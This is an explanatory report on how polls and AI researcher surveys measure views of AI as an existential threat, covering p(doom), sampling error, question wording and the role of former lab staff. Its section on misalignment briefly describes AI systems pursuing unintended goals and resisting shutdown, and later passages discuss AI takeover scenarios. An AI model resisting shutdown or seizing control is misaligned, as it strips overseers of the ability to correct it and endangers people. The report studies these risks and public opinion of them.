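# Public and expert views of AI as an existential threat, and the influence of interviews with former AI lab staff

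## What counts as an existential threat, how worry is measured and who the insiders are

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it is one, while others in the field find the idea far-fetched. Because the specialists disagree, members of the public have had to decide for themselves, and pollsters have been asking them what they think. Some of what the public hears comes from insiders, who are current or former employees of frontier labs. These labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI systems.

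In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Under this definition, the harm must be permanent. The world wars and the Spanish flu killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that they hardly show on a graph of world population. People can live through an existential catastrophe, because human extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes and another covers a civilisation that collapses and never rebuilds.

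For AI in particular, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes: every human dies, civilisation collapses beyond repair, or people permanently lose any meaningful say over where civilisation goes, possibly while living in comfort. Public polls tend to mention only survival or destruction, while surveys of researchers often add disempowerment, so the two groups may be answering different questions.

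The two main ways AI could become an existential threat are misalignment and human misuse. A system is misaligned when its goals conflict with its makers' intentions. This can happen because developers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict what it will learn, so it may pick up a goal that only resembles theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives a small example from a game. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. That error is harmless in a game, but a similar one might not be in a system more capable than people. Shutting the system down would stop it from reaching its goal, so resisting shutdown would serve almost any goal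 it had. In human misuse, the system works as its user intends, but the user intends mass harm. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither route requires a machine that is conscious or hates anybody.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It is harder to show that AI could cause extinction than that it could cause a terrible disaster, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

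### Four questions that sound like one

A hypothetical respondent answers four polls in the same month. In the first, she says AI could cause human extinction. In the second, she puts the likelihood at 5%, and in the third, she says she is "somewhat concerned." The fourth asks which problems facing the country matter most. She lists the cost of living, health care, schools and several others, but AI is not in her top ten.

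Dana's views are consistent, but she could be counted in one headline about Americans who think AI may end humanity and in another about those who do not see it as a leading problem, and both headlines would be accurate.

Her "yes" could mean that she puts the chance at one in a thousand or that she expects to die that way. Pollsters learn more by offering graded answers. In September 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico. Of these, 17% answered that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported this as more than half of Americans believing that AI could wipe out humanity. The three groups do add up to 63%, but the largest of them chose only "moderate".

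A numerical probability is more informative, but harder to give. In 2023, AI researchers answered the best-known version of the probability question, which was how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median answer of 5%, with half the answers above it and half below, and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave much higher numbers.

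In the field, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome is called their p(doom). It is a judgement rather than a measurement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating one. Each person weighs up how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) will be, and how well governments will cope. There is no history of such events to check the estimate against.

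Speakers also define doom differently. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, put about 20% on an AI takeover and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom), and the newspaper *The Independent* put the 50% in its headline. Speakers' estimates cover different time spans too. Some people estimate the risk if superhuman AI is built, while others factor in the chance that it never is.

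Pollsters usually measure concern by offering a scale. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. The university's headline combined these into 73%, a figure that would include Dana as well as people who are much more worried. How concerned a person feels depends partly on how likely the disaster seems, but also on how soon it might come and on temperament. Bostrom would probably find Dana too relaxed, since he argues that even a small probability of losing humanity's whole future matters enormously in practice. Dana might reply that she can do nothing about a 5% chance and has more immediate worries, such as this week's rent.

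Political scientists use the word salience for how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, as distinct from whether they say they are worried when asked. People have limited time and attention, so when voters start caring more about one issue, they may care less about others, according to the political science site Good Authority (2024). The most common way to measure salience is to ask an open question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. In the September 2026 figures from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which have no separate category for AI, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% the high cost of living, and 1% the advancement of computers or technology.

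That 1% is not the share of Americans who take the threat seriously. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the "most important problem" question mixes up how much an issue matters to people with how bad the situation is at the moment. People may care a great deal about national security and never mention it in peacetime. Answers also depend on what other problems people face, so a jump in food prices could push AI down the list even if everyone still thought it just as dangerous. And a question about "this country today" is poorly suited to a future, worldwide danger. Pollsters could instead ask people how important each issue is to them, but then, as Good Authority points out, a respondent can call every one of them very important.

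The four answers can also change independently. Suppose Dana hears an interview with a former lab researcher and raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%. She still answers "yes" when asked whether extinction is possible. She may or may not move from "somewhat concerned" to "very concerned", and she could easily still rank AI below the cost of living. A pollster who asked only the yes-or-no question would conclude that the interview had no effect on her, while one who asked only for a probability would report that her fear had tripled.

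### Whom the pollsters ask

In a representative poll, the respondents resemble the whole population closely enough that their answers can be used to estimate everyone's. The classic method is a probability sample, in which every adult has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting people from under-represented groups as slightly more than one person each and others as slightly less. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults in September 2026 and weighted them by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote.

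Even a well-drawn sample will differ a little from the population by luck. This chance difference is the sampling error, and pollsters express its likely size as a margin of error. For a single percentage from a simple random sample, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the share giving a certain answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning about 95 samples in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. If 50% of 1,000 people give an answer, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%.

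Estimates for small groups are much less certain. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 people within such a poll. Changes between polls are also less certain than single results, because both polls contain error. For two separate samples of 1,000, the margin on the change is about 4.4 points, so a three-point rise in concern could be due to chance.

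The formula gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for the CBS News poll, but CBS News reported 2.5, probably to allow for weighting, which makes a sample less precise. AAPOR holds that a margin of sampling error applies only to probability samples, and YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of people who signed up to take surveys. The margin reported for an online poll about AI is therefore more of a convention than a guarantee. It also doesn't account for the wording of the question, which can shift answers, or for the people who declined to take part.

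Pollsters can check a sample of adults against the census, but there is no census of AI experts, and no licence settles who is one. The term could cover anyone who publishes on machine learning, only people who study AI safety, or lab engineers who publish nothing. AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey produced the 5% median, surveyed people who had published at AI conferences, which is a sensible definition but not the only one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a smaller survey in which many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about those ideas worried least. This correlation could mean that reading about safety makes researchers worry more, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. The second would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises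 because the people heard from are not typical of their group.

Self-selection can strongly skew survey results. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before anyone had spoken. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

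### Four kinds of insider

Insiders who speak up are even less representative, since they chose to speak. They are worth hearing because they have had access to information that outsiders often lack. Developers know which data they trained a system on, what safety problems arose and how it performed in internal tests, and much of this never becomes public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. How much a particular insider knows depends on the job they held and on when and how they came to speak.

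A whistleblower discloses specific wrongdoing or a hidden danger rather than offering an opinion or a forecast. The most useful whistleblowers bring documents, such as test results and internal messages, so that outsiders can check their claims without having to trust them. But these documents are incomplete. An engineer may have the record of a failed safety test and not know that another team fixed the problem a week later. Documents can show what a company knew and did, but they cannot prove that AI will kill everyone.

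Someone who resigns and explains why may have no documents. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned of the technology's dangers. People who leave this way are the best authority on their own reasons, and may know what colleagues were building and how managers responded to objections up to the day they left. They cannot know what the company did next, and confidentiality terms may prevent them from sharing the facts that would persuade a listener. Public accounts also overrepresent worried staff, because colleagues who saw the same things and felt reassured do not usually publish letters explaining why they stayed.

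Some former employees become full-time or nearly full-time commentators. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Such commentators have time to study the whole field, and the public can compare their old predictions with what happened. But their first-hand knowledge quickly becomes outdated because the industry replaces its leading models within months. After a year or two outside, they probably still understand how a lab makes decisions, but they have to rely on published material or friends who still work there to learn what its newest system can do.

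Current employees have the most recent information. If they speak under their own names, listeners can see what job they do and judge how close they are to the matter, but they have to keep their employer happy and protect its secrets. They can be blunter if they speak anonymously, but readers then have to trust a journalist that the source exists and is well placed, and cannot tell whether "a researcher" runs the safety team or joined recently. Employees, named or anonymous, also have no special knowledge of rival labs.

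The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists gaps in scientific understanding that access to a lab cannot fill, because the developers themselves have not closed them. For example, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. When an insider reports that a system failed a safety test last month, outsiders learn something they had no way of knowing. An insider's estimate of a 20% chance of human extinction may well draw on such facts, but the step from a failed test to extinction rests mostly on argument, which outsiders can examine for themselves.

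## Up to 2023: the first warnings and the first polls

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what computers with artificial intelligence would do to society, and 39% expected more harm than good while 20% expected more good than harm. Monmouth University repeated the question in a telephone poll of 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and 42% expected more harm and 11% more good. The poll also asked how worried people were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In total, 44% were very worried (16%) or somewhat worried (28%), and 55% were not too worried or not worried at all.

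Three in ten of these people had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. Worry varied little with how much people had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, 44% were at least somewhat worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Worry varied far more with education. Among people with a high school education or less, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Many of the worried were probably drawing on films or a general unease about technology.

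Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, asked about the long run in more detail. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that they surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked people to suppose that someone could build "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the Center's report, 34% of respondents expected it to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. The 12% is at best a rough guide to views on extinction, because people could choose that option without expecting extinction, and some who chose a milder one might still have thought extinction possible.

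At the start of the survey, the same people each rated five global risks from a list of 15, judging how likely each was to happen within ten years and how much damage it would do. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, AI ranks low on both counts, far behind natural disasters, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans may not see AI as a substantial risk, or may expect the harm to come later than ten years. Some respondents may also have been thinking of everyday products such as smart speakers, since the survey had not yet described a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

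In April 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, according to *Poll* (2019), a post on the conservative news site Hot Air. Monmouth's 44% and this 57% don't establish a rising trend, because Monmouth asked about worry and Rasmussen asked about threat, and a person can consider something a threat without worrying about it.

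### Where the idea came from

Neri and Cozman (2020) argue in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* that people came to see AI as an existential threat because experts took public positions on it, rather than because of actual disasters. They collected Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people began to connect AI with risk in large numbers in the last quarter of 2014, and that most of the talk from then on was about existential risk. No AI system had killed large numbers of people by then, but Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence* that summer, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman use a theory called the social amplification of risk, in which a warning grows stronger or weaker as the media and the public pass it on.

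This account seems right about how the topic entered public conversation, but it is less convincing about what ordinary people believed. Twitter users were not a representative sample, and there had been hardly any disasters that could have influenced opinion as much as the experts did. Monmouth polled people by phone only a few months after the turning point and found that those who had heard nothing about AI were as worried as everyone else. Experts may have given people respectable terms for a fear that most of them already had.

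Hawking was also an outsider. The first lab employee to become world news over AI was Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, who told *The Washington Post* in June 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot system was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He gave more interviews and published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Other researchers could then read it, and most of them disagreed with him. Google replied that the evidence did not support him, and dismissed him the following month. Lemoine was asking people to consider the machine's interests, not predicting that it would kill anyone.

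### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults a question it had also asked in 2015, and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, up from 44%. The margin of error on that change is about 4.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. General pessimism about AI barely changed. In 2023, 73% thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 72% in 2015, and the share expecting more harm than good was also nearly the same.

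It is hard to say what caused this rise, because ChatGPT was only one of many things that happened over those eight years. The best-known warnings from former lab staff cannot have caused it, because they came after January 2023.

On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He said he had resigned so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Within days he gave interviews to the BBC, CNN and others. He worried that people with bad intentions would use the technology, and he thought companies should not scale it up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

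Hinton's departure from Google made news because one of the field's founders had changed his mind and given up his job to say so. He was not a whistleblower, since he did not accuse Google of anything and said publicly that it had acted very responsibly.

Two days later, *Fortune* published *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), which reported what Paul Christiano, another former lab researcher, had told the technology podcast Bankless the week before. Christiano gave "maybe" a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. *Fortune* used that figure in its headline and mentioned his 50% figure, the one *The Independent* chose, only in the article.

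Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and not in protest. He wanted to do more theoretical research on alignment and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. Bove explains this in the article, but a reader who saw only the headline, with "former top safety researcher" next to "humans dead", might easily think he had just quit after seeing something terrible.

For an opposing view, the *Fortune* article quoted Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Meta, who had called it "utterly impossible" that AI would develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight. But LeCun was replying to somebody else's tweet, and Christiano had not predicted anything overnight. He told Bankless that the most likely way for people to die would begin with them having "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere" and come to depend on it. If all those systems then turned on people, people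 would lose. Christiano and LeCun certainly disagreed about the risk, but because the two quotes were about different scenarios, the article did not give readers much help in seeing where.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, among them Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike Hinton and Christiano, who could speak freely because they had left, Altman and Hassabis were still running their companies. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which must have made it easier to sign, since someone with a p(doom) of 1% could agree with it as fully as someone with a p(doom) of 90%.

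CNN's media newsletter complained that the press had treated the statement as just another headline, and that some major news organisations had no article about it on their homepages. It compared this to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when newsrooms reported a growing danger without much urgency. This was one newsletter's impression of a day's news, not based on a count of articles. Editors also had a reasonable excuse, since the signatories had announced an opinion rather than a new fact. Still, if the impression was right, many Americans would have come across the year's most prominent warning as one news item among many, or missed it.

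### The first wave of polls

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions, the last of which was how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the respondents, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

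Critics on social media and in the press pointed out that the earlier questions might have frightened people. One question asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the other asked about the proposed pause and quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". The extinction question also assumed that AI could end humanity. So YouGov redesigned the poll and ran it again from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens.

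This time the pollsters dropped the question about AI overtaking humans and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. They first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then about how likely AI and eight other possible causes, such as nuclear weapons and asteroids, were to bring it about. One in ten respondents said that extinction by AI was "impossible", and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were. The result was almost identical to the first, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total.

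This is good evidence, though not proof, that the 46% was not caused by question order. YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the changes could have offset each other. Removing the frightening questions might have lowered concern, while listing nine deadly threats might have raised it.

The poll contains a hint that the list did raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 66% when it asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it. If naming nuclear weapons raises concern, naming AI probably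 does too.

AI (46%) came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of an act of God (42%) and asteroids (37%). Even an alien invasion left 25% of respondents at least somewhat concerned. A fair number of respondents will probably say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any catastrophe that a pollster mentions, and they would account for some of AI's 46%.

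Young adults were much more worried than older ones, with 60% of people under 30 concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, the oldest group was slightly more worried than the youngest. This difference may have more to do with how YouGov and Monmouth find and question people than with any change among the young. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, on an earlier poll, had already reported that young people were more than twice as likely as over-65s to expect AI to end the human race.

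80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) shows how people already worried about AI reacted to the poll. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers and ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems. It suggested that, taking the 46% at face value, people like its own staff might not need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. That is a fair conclusion, since the poll suggests that people will not be baffled by a campaigner who mentions extinction, but it does not show whether anyone will do anything about the risk.

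In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works on the same problems, polled 2,444 American adults to find out what people meant by "concerned". It asked separately about everyday worry and the likelihood of extinction. It recruited respondents from an online panel, modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and used those patterns to estimate how all American adults would answer.

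An estimated 72% of adults worried little or not at all day to day about the negative effects of AI. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many others believed in extinction within 10 years, in case some were too embarrassed to admit it. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said so, which gives little reason to think that many people were hiding their fears.

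Respondents then answered the question, "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" Nuclear war came first, with an estimated 42%. AI came last of the five specific causes, with 4%.

### How 76% and 4% can both be right

That summer the AI Policy Institute, an American group that argues for stricter rules on AI, published a poll of voters. In it, 76% said they believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and the share was almost the same among Democrats and Republicans. The poll also found that 70% agreed with a nearly word-for-word version of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

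The main polls of 2023 fall between the AI Policy Institute's figure, which alone would make Americans seem terrified of AI, and the 4%, which alone would make them seem hardly to care. The share expressing concern falls as the question gets more demanding.

| What the respondent had to say | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | AI Policy Institute | 76% |
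| At least somewhat worried that it could | Monmouth University | 55% |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| The same within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% from AI and 8% from nuclear war would tell the AI Policy Institute that AI could threaten humanity, and would tell Rethink Priorities that nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction. These answers are consistent, yet if every American gave them, 100% would call AI a possible threat in the first poll and 0% would name it the most likely cause of extinction in the second.

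In symbols, the AI Policy Institute's question comes close to asking whether a person's probability for AI is above zero:

p(AI) > 0

Rethink Priorities asked whether it is higher than the person's probability for every other cause on the list:

p(AI) > p(nuclear war), p(AI) > p(climate change), and so on

Almost everyone who passes the harder test will also pass the easier one, so the 4% can fit inside the 76%. But the 4% are not necessarily the most frightened people in the country. That group includes anyone who gives AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction and every other cause less, but it excludes Dana, whose figure is 5%.

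The two polls also surveyed different groups, one voters and the other all adults, and Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came between them. A real change of opinion could explain a little of the gap, but probably not much, since Rethink Priorities got 22%, 9% and 4% from the same people in the same survey just by changing the question.

A forced choice records only each person's top answer, so AI could have been everybody's second most likely cause and still scored zero. An open question avoids this because people can list as many dangers as they like. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that also ran a 2023 experiment on news items, let people answer in their own words. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. Few Americans thought of AI unprompted, though most would agree that it was a danger once someone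 else had raised it.

The way a poll describes AI may also affect its results. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made respondents think of robots from films. But the two polls also offered different answer options, and Rethink Priorities says it does not know why the results differed so much.

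In its second April poll, YouGov tested the effect of wording in the surest way, by giving randomly chosen people different versions of a question about the proposed pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments on either side, 61% when it mentioned the technologists' letter and their fears, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Each version went to only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two of them is more than seven points. The experiment shows that these wordings did not have a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

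### Percentages or odds

The answer scale can affect people's estimates even more than the wording does, even though a figure such as 5% means the same thing to everyone. The best evidence for this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament it ran from June to October 2022, in which specialists and people with good forecasting records estimated existential risks. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

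In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It gave them examples, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier estimate of 2%, or 1 in 50.

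It is unlikely that anyone's opinion of AI changed that much. More plausibly, many respondents thought extinction was "possible but very unlikely" and looked for a number to match. On a percentage scale, 1 or 2 sounds very unlikely. Odds make people think of lotteries and lightning, where very unlikely means one in millions. The examples probably lowered the numbers too. Because the institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A better test would give everyone the same examples and change only the scale.

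Neither figure reliably shows what the public thinks, because most respondents had probably never put a number on the risk before being asked. The 2% figure makes extinction by AI this century about as likely as rolling a double six with two dice, and the 1 in 30 million figure makes it less likely than a given baby growing up to be president.

Many specialists had thought about the numbers before, so their answers may be steadier, but the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers also came from answers in percentages. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says of his own tournament that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still thinks the numbers are worth collecting, because they can be compared with each other and followed over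 time. Those comparisons only work if the pollster keeps the same scale. If the public's median went from 2% to 4% on the same question, something would have changed, even though nobody could say whether either figure was close to people's real beliefs.

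## What AI experts have estimated, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has kept most of the questions the same, so the series is probably the best record of how researchers' views have changed.

In the first two rounds, she and her colleagues wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In the 2022 round, 738 people replied, about 17% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the team contacted everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, and offered $50 for taking part. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies (15%).

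In 2016, 2022 and 2023, survey respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The example given for the worst outcome was human extinction. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% all three times.

In 2022 the researchers began asking about extinction more directly. In the basic version of the question, they asked how likely it is that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. In another version, they replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 they added a third, which is the basic version with a 100-year time limit. Each person saw only one version, chosen at random.

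| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

Between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

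These answers are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. Similarly, YouGov's respondents worried more about nuclear weapons ending the human race than about it ending from any cause. Extinction is also one kind of extremely bad outcome, but the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes in 2023 was only 9%. Perhaps people gave lower figures for that question because their estimates for all outcomes, including good ones, had to total 100%.

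### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers give these estimates, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35, 80

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The answers total 159, so the mean is 15.9%. Four of the ten people say 10% or more. All three figures are close to the real results for the basic question in 2023.

The last two people contribute 115 of the 159 points. Without the person at 80%, the mean would fall to 8.8% and the median would still be 5%. The mean depends heavily on a few very worried researchers, but the median would be the same if the person at 80% had said 20%. A journalist who writes that "the average AI researcher" sees a 16% chance of catastrophe is giving a figure higher than most AI researchers' estimates.

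The median also has a weakness, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the two people who answered 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by one point, to 16.9%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median on the basic question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median seems to have doubled mostly because a modest number of people moved from just under 10% to 10% or above.

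This round's estimate replaces the 5% figure that people still often quote. Its response rate was lower, at 10% (2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations), and the final analysis included 1,580 people. The data were also 21 months old when published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### Who answered and who did not

Most of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not reply. In the most extreme case, all of them would have answered 0%, and the share of all invited researchers giving 10% or more would be below 8% (the 15% response rate times the 51% of respondents who gave such an answer is about 7.7%). Nobody seriously proposes this, but the response rate alone does not rule it out.

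AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written by Grace, offers some better evidence on whether people worried about extinction were overrepresented. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so those people had no obvious reason to be more eager to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

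That last check strongly supports the median, but it supports the mean less. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in these social effects, and Grace thinks AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part. A tenth of the sample can barely change the median, but it can raise the mean considerably if its members give answers like 50% or 80%.

Another complaint is that asking the question creates the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats. It also reported critics' view that such scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This is mainly an argument about what deserves attention, and the estimates could be accurate even if the critics are right. In response to suspicion about the funders,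 Grace says that much of the money went on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

A more serious problem is that answers can depend on whether a survey asks for percentages or odds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for odds and gave examples of rare events, their estimates were hundreds of thousands of times lower than when it asked for percentages. Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if somebody asked a few hundred AI researchers for odds and got roughly the same result as with percentages.

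Grace concedes that because the survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, it is unclear how much of a researcher's 10% estimate refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she suspects that the share for extinction may be low. Calling the result a "risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond what the researchers said.

### Probable enough to matter, but not the main worry

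In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a larger group of researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The team, based at University College London, invited 99,516 people with AI-related papers in an online archive and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it as a tool. It was therefore broader than AI Impacts' sample, but its members were probably less involved, on average, in building advanced systems.

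The 3% and AI Impacts' 51% come from questions about different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that one survey is wrong. The questions also differed when 76% of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity and only 4% of adults named it as the most likely cause of extinction. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2070 and a near certainty of election disinformation next year might well name disinformation. Portfolio.hu makes the same point. AI Impacts' respondents followed this pattern in 2024, when 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

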